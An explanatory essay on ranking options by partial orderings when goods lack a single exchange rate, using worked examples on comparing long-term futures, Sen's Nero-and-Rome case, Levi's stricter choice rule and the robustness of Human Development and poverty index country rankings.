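# Ranking futures by dominance and partial orderings when goods have no single exchange rate

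## How several weightings yield one incomplete ranking

A partial ordering is a ranking that may leave some pairs of items unranked but is still transitive, which means that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. Economists and philosophers use partial orderings to compare outcomes that differ in several goods when people accept more than one rate of exchange between those goods. The economist Amartya Sen (2016) argues in *Reason and Justice* that careful reasoning can properly end in such a ranking, and that gaps in it need not mean that someone stopped thinking too early. He calls this kind of ranking a quasi-ordering, and his theory of partial comparability applies the same idea to gains and losses that fall on different people.

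Long-term futures are hard to put in a single ranking because they can differ in how many people live in them, how well those people fare, what they know, how free and equal they are, and how much their lives vary. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a future in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, happy and free, with war over and nature restored. They then list ways in which a serious moral view could still find that future far short of what humanity might have had. On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, a civilisation that stays in one solar system gives up almost all the welfare a galaxy could hold. Someone who thinks that knowledge, friendship and beauty make a life go well, as well as pleasure, may see little worth in a world of beings that feel constant bliss and do nothing else. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry mainly that future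 people will act on the wrong view. But the same conflict can arise for one person who cares about both welfare and freedom, finds several ways of weighing them reasonable, and has no further reason to choose one.

Ranking futures becomes difficult when the ranking depends on the exchange rate between goods and the evaluator has no single rate to apply. A difference in kind between the goods does not cause this difficulty by itself. Sen points out that a person who loves bananas and hates apples chooses the banana without a common unit for fruit.

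### Three futures and a range of weights

Suppose an evaluator scores three futures on two goods, say welfare and freedom, and gets A = (10, 4), B = (6, 7) and C = (5, 5). To compare them she needs a value function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. Put a weight t on the first good and 1 − t on the second, and the three futures come to:

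- A: 10t + 4(1 − t) = 4 + 6t
- B: 6t + 7(1 − t) = 7 − t
- C: 5t + 5(1 − t) = 5

Each t is one way of weighing the goods. An admissible weighting is one that the evaluator accepts as reasonable, and this evaluator accepts every t from 0.4 to 0.7 and no others. She thinks a unit of the first good is worth between two thirds of a unit and two and a third units of the second.

| Future | t = 0 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 | t = 1 |
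|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6.4 | 7 | 8.2 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The intersection ordering ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every admissible weighting does. It follows that x is better than y when every admissible weighting puts x at least as high and at least one puts it strictly higher. Here both A and B are better than C. Between A and B the weightings split: the two values cross at t = 3/7, or about 0.43, with B ahead below that point and A ahead above it. Since the admissible range includes weights on both sides, A and B are unranked, which is to say that neither is better and they are not equally good. (All these values are straight lines in t, so checking the two ends of the range is enough to settle any comparison.)

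A ranking is complete if it ranks every pair of options, and this one does not. Economists long treated completeness as a basic requirement of rational preference, though with some unease. Von Neumann and Morgenstern included it among their axioms for expected utility but called it "very dubious". In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory without it. He thought all the axioms implausible as descriptions of real people, but he found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) quote this line with approval in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*.

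The ranking is transitive despite its gaps. If every admissible weighting puts x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then every one puts x at least as high as z. Conversely, *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) notes, citing a result of Evren and Ok, that every transitive ranking on which each item is at least as good as itself comes from some set of value functions, however many gaps it has. One proof uses, for each outcome z, the function that assigns 1 to everything at least as good as z and 0 to everything else. Functions like these are not recognisable as ways of weighing welfare against freedom, so the theorem does not show that every such ranking comes from a set of plausible weightings. For gambles, the functions should average the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. McCarthy and colleagues show that even the natural consistency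 and continuity conditions do not always guarantee a suitable set of such functions.

### Dominance on each good and agreement among weightings

A and B both beat C, but for different reasons. B dominates C because it has more of each good. One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every respect that counts and better in at least one. We can rank B above C without a view about weights, since B ranks higher at every t from 0 to 1.

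A has less of the second good than C, 4 against 5, and scores higher overall only when t, the weight on the first good, is above 1/6. An evaluator who set t at 0.1 would prefer C, scoring it 5 and A 4.6. Ranking A above C therefore depends on a substantive judgement that such low weights are unreasonable. We can also call this dominance if we treat each weighting as a respect in which A and C are compared, but people who accept the scores and reject the range of weights have no reason to accept the result.

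Narrowing the range of admissible weights can therefore add comparisons to the ranking but can never reverse one. If every t from 0 to 1 is admissible, the ranking contains only "B is better than C". Limiting t to between 0.4 and 0.7 adds "A is better than C". Raising the lower limit to 0.5 adds "A is better than B", which completes the order. A scores 7 to B's 6.5 when t is 0.5, and its lead is larger at higher values of t. Cato and Fleurbaey (2023), in *Fair social quasi-orderings*, describe a similar progression for ways of dividing goods among people. It starts with the Pareto comparison, which approves a change only if someone gains and no one loses, and which doesn't take fairness into account. It ends with complete social orderings, each of which commits its user to one contestable way of measuring who is worst off. Cato and Fleurbaey propose two new criteria between these extremes.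 They think judgements of this kind are more secure because they do not depend on a choice of reference point.

The middle levels still require someone to set exact limits on the weights. If the lower limit is 0.42, A and B are unranked, but if it is 0.43, A is better. It is hard to imagine an argument about welfare and freedom that would justify choosing one of those limits over the other. Supervaluation, a method for reasoning with vague judgements, has a version of the same problem because it has the same structure, with precise readings of the judgement in place of weightings.

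The form of the value function matters as well as the weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of a future's value as a product of many factors, so that one very low score drags down the whole. Multiplying the two scores gives 40 for A, 42 for B and 25 for C. If an evaluator accepts this function alongside the weighted sums, A and B remain unranked even when the lower limit on t is raised to 0.5, though both still beat C. The set of value functions need not be limited to a few simple formulas. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, start from axioms about how to rank distributions of welfare and derive a set of value functions, which they read as the range of views in a society about how much inequality matters. They have in mind cases like climate policy and pandemics, where people disagree about inequality but still have to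 act.

*The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on aligning AI systems with human values, raises a more basic objection. It grants that keeping a set of non-dominated options is a real improvement on adding everything up into one number, but denies that this escapes the problem, because there is no right weighting to know and any application to a particular case forces the trade-off anyway. The first reason seems to me to count less against the intersection ordering than against a single weighted sum, since "A is better than C" does not require any particular t to be correct. A pluralist who rejects all numerical weights can still keep "B is better than C", which does not depend on them. The second reason is harder to answer, because the limits 0.4 and 0.7 are themselves judgements about trade-offs, and anyone who has to pick between A and B will give up some of one good for some of the other.

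### Why unranked does not mean equally good

Neither A nor B is better, but they are not tied either, as a small improvement to A shows. Suppose A+ is (10.1, 4), the same as A with slightly more of the first good. A+ is better than A at every admissible weight, so if A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B too. But at t = 0.4, A+ is worth 6.44 and B is worth 6.6, so A+ and B are still unranked. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the classic example, a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist in which slightly improving the legal career does not make it the better choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the argument's history back to the 1950s. A large enough improvement does rank A above B. If A's first score rises to 10.5, A ties with B at t = 0.4 and beats it everywhere else in the range.

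Philosophers disagree about how to interpret such cases, and the interpretation affects what one should do. Some think that one option is better or the two are equal, and we just do not know which. On that reading there is a correct t between 0.4 and 0.7, and the evaluator could treat it like any other unknown quantity. If she thought every value in the range equally likely, the average of 0.55 would give A 7.3 and B 6.45, and she would choose A. John Broome and others hold that "better" is vague here, as "bald" is, so it is indeterminate which relation holds. Ruth Chang thinks that two such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. *The Specification Trap* denies that the evaluator is missing any fact about the weights, and if that is right, it makes no sense to average over t as though it were an unknown quantity. The intersection ordering is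 formal and fits any of these readings.

### Choosing when no option is best

An option is maximal if no available option is better, and optimal if it is at least as good as every other. In a complete ranking, every maximal option is also optimal. Among A, B and C, however, A and B are both maximal and nothing is optimal. Sen thinks much moral and political philosophy wrongly assumes that reasoning about a choice is unfinished until we have found an optimal option.

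In his example, a man named Ashraf can stop one of two terrorist attacks. The first would destroy the historic city of Nineveh and kill no one, and the second would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After all the reasoning he can manage, Ashraf cannot rank either outcome above the other or call them equally bad. He can still judge that losing Nineveh is better than losing all of Syria. If the alternatives include many worse disasters, he has good reason to choose one of the two unranked outcomes over the rest. Likewise, an evaluator comparing the three futures has no grounds for choosing A over B but excellent grounds for rejecting C.

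Sen distinguishes gaps in a ranking that would remain after any amount of reflection from gaps that more information or thought could close. Even with the second kind, a person may have to choose before they have finished judging, which Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls "decisional inescapability". Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better, although eating either would have been better than starving.

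More thought sometimes makes the weights irrelevant. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models an agent with two kinds of value and an unsettled weight between them, and shows that reflecting on the values can reveal an action that does better on both. Suppose the evaluator reconsiders A and finds that she underrated its freedom, which deserves an 8. Then A = (10, 8) dominates B, and she can rank the two without settling t. But this requires that such an option exist, and for many pairs of futures it may not.

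Chang denies that choosing a maximal option is enough. She holds that a choice can be justified only if one option is better than, worse than, equal to or on a par with the other, so there can be no rational choice between truly incomparable options. Another worry concerns sequences of choices. Someone who has A+ may swap it for B, since the two are unranked, and later swap B for A for the same reason. She has never picked an option that was worse than an available alternative, yet she has ended up with A, which is worse than A+. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome replies that this is not irrational if she has disowned the first choice by the time she makes the second, and that the puzzle arises only for someone who endorses both at once. His reply requires people to keep track of their past decisions, which is hard for one person and harder for a society that makes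 its choices over generations.

The usefulness of a partial ordering in a given case therefore depends on which comparisons all admissible weightings agree on, and on what one should do when they agree on none.

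## Sen's example of Nero and Rome: comparing totals without exact weights

Sen worked out the intersection ordering for cases where the weights fall on people instead of goods. He asked whether Nero gained more welfare when Rome burned than all the other Romans lost. He obviously did not, but to say so we have to compare his enjoyment with other people's suffering, and no one knows the exact rate of exchange between them. Sen argued that we do not need to know it. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes this as a compromise between economists who rely on precise comparisons between people and those who think such comparisons are impossible or even meaningless.

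In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) recounts how, from the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that comparing one person's utility with another's has no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," Robbins wrote. Economists who accepted this relied on the Pareto comparison instead. That test does not count the burning of Rome as a loss, because Nero gains from it. Kenneth Arrow then proved that any procedure that builds a complete social ranking from individual rankings alone and meets a short list of mild conditions must make one person a dictator.

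Sen's theory drops two assumptions behind this result. It allows some comparison between one person's gain and another's, and it does not require a complete ranking. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) pointed out that economists had studied only full comparability and no comparability, although people often make judgements that need something in between. He developed a continuum of assumptions between these extremes and covered the subject in two chapters of *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (2017; first published in 1970).

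### From welfare numbers to a ranking

The model starts with a welfare number for each person in each outcome. Each person has a separate scale. We can say that Nero gains twice as much from the fire as from a banquet, but not yet that he gains five times what a particular Roman loses. To add the numbers up we need a weight for each person, which converts that person's units into common ones. Call the weights w₁ to wₙ, and let dᵢ be the change in person i's welfare when we move from outcome y to outcome x. The change in total welfare is then

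w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Since nobody knows the right weights, Sen works with a set of them. Outcome x ranks at least as high as y exactly when this sum is zero or more under every admissible weighting. Pivato describes the set as a convex cone, which means that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes nothing and any mixture of two admissible weightings is also admissible.

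The zero points of the personal scales make no difference here. If we add 100 to all of Nero's numbers, his welfare goes up by 100 both with and without the fire, so the difference between the two stays the same. Comparing totals for a fixed population therefore takes only what Sen called unit comparability, a common unit for gains and losses. Full comparability also lets us say who is better off than whom, which we need to know to apply a rule that favours the worst-off.

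Suppose that the fire gives Nero 10 units of welfare and takes 2 units from each of nine other Romans. With equal weights, total welfare falls by 8. Nero's gain equals the others' losses only if he counts 1.8 times as much as the average victim, so the fire is worse on every weighting in which no one counts 1.8 or more times as much as anyone else. An evaluator who thinks that one person's unit might be worth up to 1.5 times another's can therefore condemn the fire without choosing exact weights. If she allowed Nero to count up to double, his gain could be worth 20 against the others' loss of 18, but the fire would still be worse with equal weights, so the two outcomes would be unranked.

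Rome had far more than ten inhabitants. If a million victims each lost 2 units, Nero would have to count 200,000 times as much as the average victim for his gain from the fire to equal their combined loss.

### Between no comparability and full comparability

If the evaluator admits all positive weights, she gets the Pareto ordering, because the total cannot fall when nobody loses, but a large enough weight on any one person's loss makes it fall. If she admits only one weighting, every comparison has a definite answer, and she gets the complete utilitarian ordering.

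The rankings in between are nested because, as with the weights on welfare and freedom, shrinking the set removes possible disagreements and can only add comparisons. (There is one small qualification. "Better" can turn into "equally good" if the only weightings left are ones on which the two outcomes tie.)

To see the steps, we can set a limit k and allow every weighting that counts no one more than k times as much as anyone else. The weighting least favourable to a change gives each loser k times the weight of each gainer. A change is therefore better on every allowed weighting if the gains add up to at least k times the losses, and worse if the losses add up to at least k times the gains (for any k above 1). Here are four possible changes for a Rome of ten people, each compared with leaving things as they are.

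| Change | Break-even ratio | k = 1.2 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire: one gains 10, nine lose 2 each | 1.8 | worse | worse | unranked | unranked |
| Aqueduct: nine gain 1 each, one loses 3 | 3 | better | better | better | unranked |
| Games: five gain 4 each, five lose 3 each | 1.33 | better | unranked | unranked | unranked |
| Good harvest: ten gain 1 each | none | better | better | better | better |

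At a limit of 1.2, the evaluator can judge all four changes, even though she has not settled on exact weights. An incomplete way of comparing people can therefore be enough to decide all the choices at hand. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, characterises the least comparison between people needed to rank any two given outcomes. In the table, this minimum is the break-even ratio. Blackorby's procedure is more elaborate, because a person's weight varies across outcomes and people have more say, in a sense, the more strongly they feel about the pair in question. It too produces a nested sequence of partial orderings.

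The degree of comparability can be measured on a scale from 0 to 1, but a higher number does not always mean a more complete ranking. For any two people, the measure divides the lowest admissible value of their relative weight by the highest. It equals 1 when the exchange rate is exact and approaches 0 as the limits disappear. With the limit k it is 1/k², or about 0.31 when k is 1.8. Suppose one evaluator lets Nero count between half and twice as much as each other Roman, which gives 0.25, and another lets him count between two and four times as much, which gives 0.5. If the nine victims each lost 3 units instead of 2, the fire would break even when Nero counted 2.7 times as much as each of them. The first evaluator would condemn the fire because 2.7 is above the whole range, while the second could not rank it because 2.7 falls inside the range.

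A single scale of comparability works only if the sets of weights are nested, for instance because the limits for every pair of people loosen and tighten together. Any theorem that ranks partial orderings by their degree of comparability needs such a condition. *Interpersonal Comparison and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1972) is a one-page correction to Sen's original paper. The nesting of the rankings in the table still holds without the condition, because it relies only on one set of weights containing another.

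### Disagreement about inequality

A total doesn't reflect how welfare is distributed. In his Nobel lecture, Sen objects that utilitarianism would give a smaller share of income to a person who gets less enjoyment from it because of a disability. People who agree on how to compare Nero's gains with a baker's losses might still disagree about how much worse it is for a loss to fall on the baker, who had less to begin with.

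The set of value functions that Miyagishima and Yoshida (April 2026) derive leaves room for this disagreement. They impose four conditions on a partial ordering:

- Continuity: the ranking does not jump when welfare levels change by tiny amounts.
- Strong Pareto: an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses.
- The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle: moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without swapping their positions, leaves the outcome at least as good.
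- Separability: people who fare the same in both outcomes do not affect how the two compare.

Under these conditions, each function in the set converts each person's welfare into a score and adds up the scores. The conversion is increasing and concave, so an extra unit of welfare raises the score, but never by more for a better-off person than for a worse-off one. Miyagishima and Yoshida present this as the first result on incomplete rankings of welfare distributions that allows for disagreement about inequality.

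Suppose two people could have welfare levels of (9, 1), (4, 4) or (5, 5), and the evaluator accepts three functions for comparing these outcomes. The first adds the two welfare levels, the second adds their square roots, and the third adds their natural logarithms.

| Distribution | Plain sum | Square roots | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 10 | 4 | 2.20 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 2.77 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 4.47 | 3.22 |

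Here (5, 5) is better than both (9, 1) and (4, 4), which are unranked against each other. The fire is easier to rank. Suppose Nero starts with 50 units and each of the nine Romans with 10. A unit then counts for at least as much when a Roman loses it as when Nero gains it, so the Romans' total loss of 18 units outweighs Nero's gain of 10 on every function of this kind.

This assumes that we can compare levels of welfare between people, as well as gains and losses. An evaluator unsure about both the weights on persons and how much inequality matters would have to let both vary, and would generally end up with more gaps in the ranking. Separability is also open to dispute. It allows the Romans to rank plans for Rome without finding out how people are doing in Alexandria, but an egalitarian might think it matters whether the Romans are already worse off than the Alexandrians.

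Individuals may also be unable to rank some risky options, even for themselves. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) considers societies of such people and proposes that if no member can compare two options, a social planner should not try to compare them either.

### Gaps that may close and gaps that will not

At a limit of 2, the evaluator cannot rank holding the games against doing nothing. Whether she should keep thinking depends on why her ranking has this gap. Sen calls a gap tentative if it could still close and assertive if it would remain. Hers is tentative if she allows a wide range of weights because she has not yet asked the Romans how much they enjoy games. It is assertive if she has learned everything relevant about them and still finds several exchange rates reasonable.

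When a ranking has an assertive gap, every question about it still has an answer. "The games are at least as good as doing nothing" is false, and so is "doing nothing is at least as good as the games". Sen thinks that anyone who insists that one of these must be true should give a reason. He does not accept the reason that complete rankings would make decisions easier, because it assumes that people cannot choose reasonably without a complete ranking.

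Sen reads Buridan's ass as having a tentative gap in its ranking, since one of the haystacks was very likely bigger or tastier. Telling the ass to find out more doesn't settle what it should do now. Neither does telling it to think harder, because people often fail to see what follows from things they already know, as when they are stuck on a mathematical puzzle. Sen recommends choosing a maximal option whether a gap is tentative or assertive. The kind of gap still affects when to choose, since waiting might help if the gap is tentative but not if it is assertive.

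### Levi's stricter rule

The philosopher Isaac Levi allowed fewer options. His rule permits an option only if it is best on at least one admissible value function, and every mixture of admissible functions is also admissible. *Optimization and Beyond* (2024) uses Levi's term for this, V-admissibility. Decision theorists usually call it E-admissibility when the functions give the expected values of gambles.

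Suppose the Romans have three plans for rebuilding after the fire, and two value functions, one for housing and one for temples. The housing plan scores (10, 0), the temple plan (0, 10) and a mixed plan (4, 4). The mixed plan is maximal, because each of the others scores lower than it on one of the functions. But if the first function has weight t and the second 1 − t, the housing plan scores 10t, the temple plan 10(1 − t) and the mixed plan 4. Either the housing plan or the temple plan scores at least 5 for every t, so the mixed plan is never best and Levi's rule excludes it. If it scored (6, 6) instead, it would be best or tied for best for every t from 0.4 to 0.6.

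Sen's rule needs only the order in which each function ranks the plans, but Levi's rule needs more. If only the two original functions were admissible, without their mixtures, even a plan that scored (9, 9) would fail Levi's rule, since each function gives some other plan a 10. Adding the mixtures makes that plan permissible but doesn't change the intersection ordering, because whenever both functions agree about a pair, all their mixtures agree as well. The size of the scores matters too. If we replace every score by its square root, each function still ranks the three plans in the same order, but with equal weights the mixed plan now gets 2 and the others about 1.58, so Levi's rule would allow it. We can therefore use his rule only if differences between scores mean something.

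One argument for Levi's view is that a Roman who picks the mixed plan cannot name any weighting she accepts that makes it the best choice. A coin toss between housing and temples would also have an expected score of (5, 5), which is better than the mixed plan on both functions. If the Romans are willing to toss a coin and to judge gambles by their expected scores, the mixed plan is no longer even maximal.

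But whichever way the coin lands, the city ends up with either no new houses or no new temples. Someone who wants to avoid that has a sensible reason to choose the mixed plan. Levi could reply that this concern belongs in the list of value functions. If we multiply the two scores, for example, the mixed plan gets 16 and the others get 0, so anyone who accepts that function can choose the mixed plan under his rule too. This reply seems right, but it means people who use Levi's rule have to be confident that their list is complete, whereas Sen's rule permits the mixed plan even if they didn't think to include the product.

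*Optimization and Beyond* argues that Sen's rule does not justify a choice, and that someone with unranked options and no best one faces a hard choice, with no rationally justified way to make it. The paper distinguishes two readings of the rule. On the first, a person may choose an option as long as no available option is better. On the second, which some of Sen's followers also use, people should treat unranked maximal options as if they were equally good. The second reading faces the small-improvement problem, because the temple plan would have to count as equal both to the housing plan and to a slightly better version of it. The first reading avoids this problem but gives no reason to pick housing over temples, and Sen does not think there has to be one.

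### Is the set of weights arbitrary too?

Sen replaces an exact weighting with a set of weightings, but someone still has to choose the set. An upper limit of 1.8 on Nero's weight is no easier to defend than exact limits on the weights for welfare and freedom. So an objector can say that Sen has only replaced one arbitrary choice with another.

The choice of limit affects some comparisons much more than others. With nine victims, whether to condemn the fire depends on whether the limit is above or below 1.8, but with a million victims any limit up to 200,000 gives the same answer. Pivato thinks many public decisions need only crude comparisons. His examples include moving wealth from the extremely rich to the desperately poor, paying for disaster relief, and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a plague. In such cases an analyst can report the break-even ratio and let readers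 check it against their own limits. The number of comparisons this robust depends on the data, as work on country rankings illustrates.

People who disagree about the limit could also agree to use the widest set of weightings that any of them proposes, since everyone would then support every comparison that survives. But one extreme proposal can remove nearly all the comparisons. Nero might insist on a weighting that counts him a million times over. To exclude it, the others need an argument about which weightings are reasonable.

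Sen's account of ethical reasoning provides a partial basis for excluding some weights. He holds that a claim counts as an ethical reason only if it stands up to scrutiny, and that self-serving claims fail. His example is Philip the Bastard in Shakespeare's *King John*, who plans to denounce the rich while he is poor and beggary once he is rich. Nero's weighting has the same fault, since he would presumably give it up if he were one of the victims. But requiring impartiality does not determine how far apart the remaining weights may be.

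Pivato looks for evidence in comparisons that people already make. If one family is healthy and safe and another is in a concentration camp, hardly anyone doubts which is better off. People also compare themselves with their own past and future selves, who may have different personalities and tastes, as when they say they were happier after leaving a job or save money because they expect to need it more later. Pivato thinks that someone who can compare minds across their own life can probably compare at least some other minds too. A sceptic can answer that we remember our own past but nobody else's, and the inference from one's own life to a stranger's does look weaker than Pivato suggests. Such comparisons may be enough to rule out a ratio of 200,000, but they would not help anyone choose between 1.7 and 1.9.

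A complete ranking also requires these judgements. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, study cases where people cannot fully rank their own options. The information then gives a range for each person's well-being instead of a single number, and any method that turns those ranges into a complete ranking involves a normative choice. Choosing a single set of weights on persons is also a normative choice. It means rejecting every other set, including those very close to it, which is harder to justify than rejecting only the extremes.

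## Country development rankings under many sets of weights

Economists who build development indices, like people comparing futures, have to combine several goods without an agreed exchange rate. But the economists have scores for more than a hundred countries, so they can count how many pairs of countries stay in the same order when the weights vary.

### Two indices and their weights

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ranks countries by the Human Development Index (HDI), which covers health (life expectancy at birth), education (the years of schooling adults have had and children can expect), and living standards (national income per person). According to Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* (2026), the index uses the logarithm of income because extra income matters less as a country gets richer. It then combines the three scores by a geometric mean, the cube root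 of their product. Before 2010, UNDP used a plain average.

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) has the same three dimensions but starts by assessing each person. Alkire, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025*, describe a version that covers 109 countries and 6.3 billion people. Of its ten indicators, the two for health and two for education have a weight of 1/6 each, and the six for living standards, such as electricity and safe drinking water, have a weight of 1/18 each. A person counts as poor if the indicators on which they fall short have a combined weight of at least one third. The index multiplies the share of people who are poor by the average combined weight of the indicators on which poor people fall short. Tanzania has a larger share of poor people than Senegal (47.2% against 45.1%), but the average combined weight is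 higher in Senegal (50.2% against 46.9%). Senegal therefore ranks as slightly poorer, with an MPI of 0.226 against Tanzania's 0.221.

Both indices give the three dimensions equal weight. Alkire and colleagues justify this by saying that the dimensions are roughly equal in normative importance, which leaves room for slightly different weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, report that supporters of equal weights usually admit that the dimensions almost certainly differ in importance, but see no accepted basis for any other choice. Weights derived from statistical patterns in the data are hard to interpret, and weights based on people's values raise the question of whose values to use. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, say that most such indices remain controversial partly because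 their weights are chosen arbitrarily.

### How far the weights can move

In a revised version of the 2009 paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) start from a baseline set of weights and calculate how far the weights can move before two countries change places. Let e be the fraction of the distance the weights may move from the baseline towards any extreme, where one good gets all the weight. With three goods and equal baseline weights, an e of 0.25 lets each weight vary between 25% and 50%, and an e of 1 allows any weights.

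Suppose that the index is a weighted sum and that x leads y by A at the baseline. Let B be x's largest shortfall on any one good, or zero if it has none. When the weights move a fraction e towards an extreme, x's new lead is 1 − e times its baseline lead plus e times its lead at that extreme. The worst extreme for x puts all the weight on the good where it trails by B. So x stays ahead, or at worst level, exactly when

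(1 − e)A − eB ≥ 0, or equivalently e ≤ A/(A + B)

As with the weights on welfare and freedom, we only need to check the corners of the range. If B is zero, the limit is 1 and no weights can put y ahead.

For example, let x = (0.9, 0.7, 0.6) and y = (0.6, 0.6, 0.7). At equal weights x scores 0.733 and y scores 0.633, so A is 0.1. Option x trails only on the third good, also by 0.1, so the limit is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5. At that limit the third good has a weight of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each, and both options score 0.667. Shifting more weight to the third good, equally from the other two, puts y ahead.

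The limit depends on the baseline weights. If we start from 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, x leads by only 0.02, and the limit falls to 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17. Foster and colleagues interpret 1 − e as the evaluator's confidence in the baseline weights, so the test suits someone who has a best guess about them. An evaluator who accepts a range of weights without favouring any of them would have to check the corners of that range instead.

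The same test works for a geometric index if we compute A and B from the logarithms of the scores, because the logarithm of the index is a weighted sum of those logarithms and taking logarithms doesn't change which option ranks higher. In the example, A becomes 0.135 and B becomes 0.154, which lowers the limit to 0.47. The geometric index compares scores proportionally, so scoring 0.1 against 0.2 is a much bigger shortfall than scoring 0.8 against 0.9. An evaluator who accepts both the sum and the geometric index has to use the lower of the two limits. But if x scores at least as high on every good, it stays ahead on either index.

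The order of Türkiye and Kuwait in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) is very fragile. Türkiye ranks 51st with an HDI of 0.853 and Kuwait 52nd with 0.852. People in Kuwait live about three years longer and have much higher incomes, while people in Türkiye get more schooling. On the index's scales from 0 to 1, Türkiye scores about 0.88 for health, 0.80 for education and 0.88 for income, and Kuwait scores about 0.93, 0.70 and 0.96. The test for a geometric index gives a limit of about 0.02, so Kuwait moves ahead if the weight on income rises from 33.3% to about 35% and the other two weights fall equally.

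### How many country pairs keep their order

Foster and colleagues applied the test to HDI data for 177 countries in 2004, when the index was still a plain average. In 10,875 of the 15,576 pairs, or about 70%, one country was at least as good on all three dimensions, so no weights could reverse the order. With e at 0.25, about 92% of pairs kept their order.

As e increases, the share falls almost in a straight line. Each extra tenth costs about 3 percentage points, which implies that about 85% of pairs keep their order when e is 0.5. (The share can never rise, for the same reason that a wider range of weights on the Romans could only remove comparisons.)

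The size of a country's lead is a poor guide to whether the lead would survive:

| Comparison in 2004 | Lead at equal weights (A) | Largest shortfall (B) | Limit on e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia over Sweden | 0.006 | none | 1 |
| Iceland over the United States | 0.012 | 0.031, on income | 0.28 |
| Ireland over Canada | 0.006 | 0.037, on health | 0.14 |

Australia leads Sweden by the same margin as Ireland leads Canada. Australia scores higher than Sweden on every measure, so its lead doesn't depend on the weights, but Canada overtakes Ireland if health gets somewhat more weight. Iceland's lead over its rival is twice as large as Australia's but much less secure.

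Alkire, Kanagaratnam and colleagues (2022) tested the MPI's country comparisons in *Revising the Global Multidimensional Poverty Index*, using survey data on 8.8 million people in 105 countries. Almost 90% of the comparisons held under the alternative weights they considered plausible, and 95% held under a range of poverty cutoffs. They present this as a way to carry out Sen's suggestion that a plural society might use "ranges of weights on which we may find some agreement". But they looked only at changes near the published weights, so their 90% doesn't measure how many comparisons would hold under every possible weighting, and we can't compare it directly with the 92% for the HDI.

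The A/(A + B) test doesn't work for the MPI as a whole, because changing the weights can change who counts as poor. Someone who is undernourished and lacks electricity, safe water and adequate housing has a deprivation score of 1/6 + 3/18, or one third, which is just enough to count as poor. If we raise the weight on education to a half and lower the other two dimensions to a quarter each, the same person scores 1/8 + 3/24, or one quarter, and no longer counts as poor. A country's index can jump as the weights change, so two countries might swap places at weights in the middle of a range even if their order is the same at every corner of it.

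However, the Life Course Centre, an Australian research centre, reports that Azpitarte, Gallegos and Yalonetzky found poverty comparisons based on measures of this type "highly sensitive" to changes in weights, cutoffs and the formula for poverty. This need not contradict Alkire and colleagues, since a ranking can be stable under weights close to the baseline but change a lot under weights further away. Permanyer's *Uncertainty and robustness in composite indices rankings* (2012) proposes measuring how quickly the admissible rankings diverge as the set of weights grows.

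### Why correlated goods make ranking easier

Many HDI comparisons hold under every set of weights because countries that do well on one dimension tend to do well on the others. Kendall's tau measures this correlation for two goods. It takes the number of pairs in which one country is higher on both goods, subtracts the number in which each country is higher on one, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, the share of pairs whose order is the same under every weighting is exactly (1 + tau)/2. This share is 100% for perfectly correlated goods, 50% for unrelated goods and 0% when one good always falls as the other rises.

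With more than two goods, the two least correlated goods set an upper bound on the share of country pairs with a fixed order. In the 2004 HDI data, tau was 0.66 for health and income, 0.58 for education and income, and 0.55 for health and education, so at most about 78% of country pairs could have had a fixed order. If the three dimensions had been independent, the share would have been 25%, because the country that leads on the first would have an even chance of leading on each of the others.

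Foster and colleagues also looked at the Index of Economic Freedom and at three versions of the Environmental Performance Index. The last column of this table shows the share we would expect if the components were independent.

| Index | Components | Pairs no weights can reverse | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development, 1998 | 3 | 73.2% | 25% |
| Human Development, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% | 25% |
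| Environmental Performance | 2 | 47.4% | 50% |
| Environmental Performance | 6 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Economic Freedom | 10 | 6.5% | 0.2% |
| Environmental Performance | 10 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The three environmental rows use the same underlying data. The share drops as components are added because the two-component version averages indicators that rank countries differently, with weights that the test doesn't vary. The number of components alone doesn't lower the share, since adding an exact copy of a component and splitting its weight changes nothing. The HDI also fixes weights this way when it combines two measures of schooling into one education score. Similarly, an evaluator who treats "welfare" as a single good when comparing futures has already decided how to weigh pleasure against friendship or health. If she splits welfare into separate goods, she may no longer be able to rank many pairs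 of futures.

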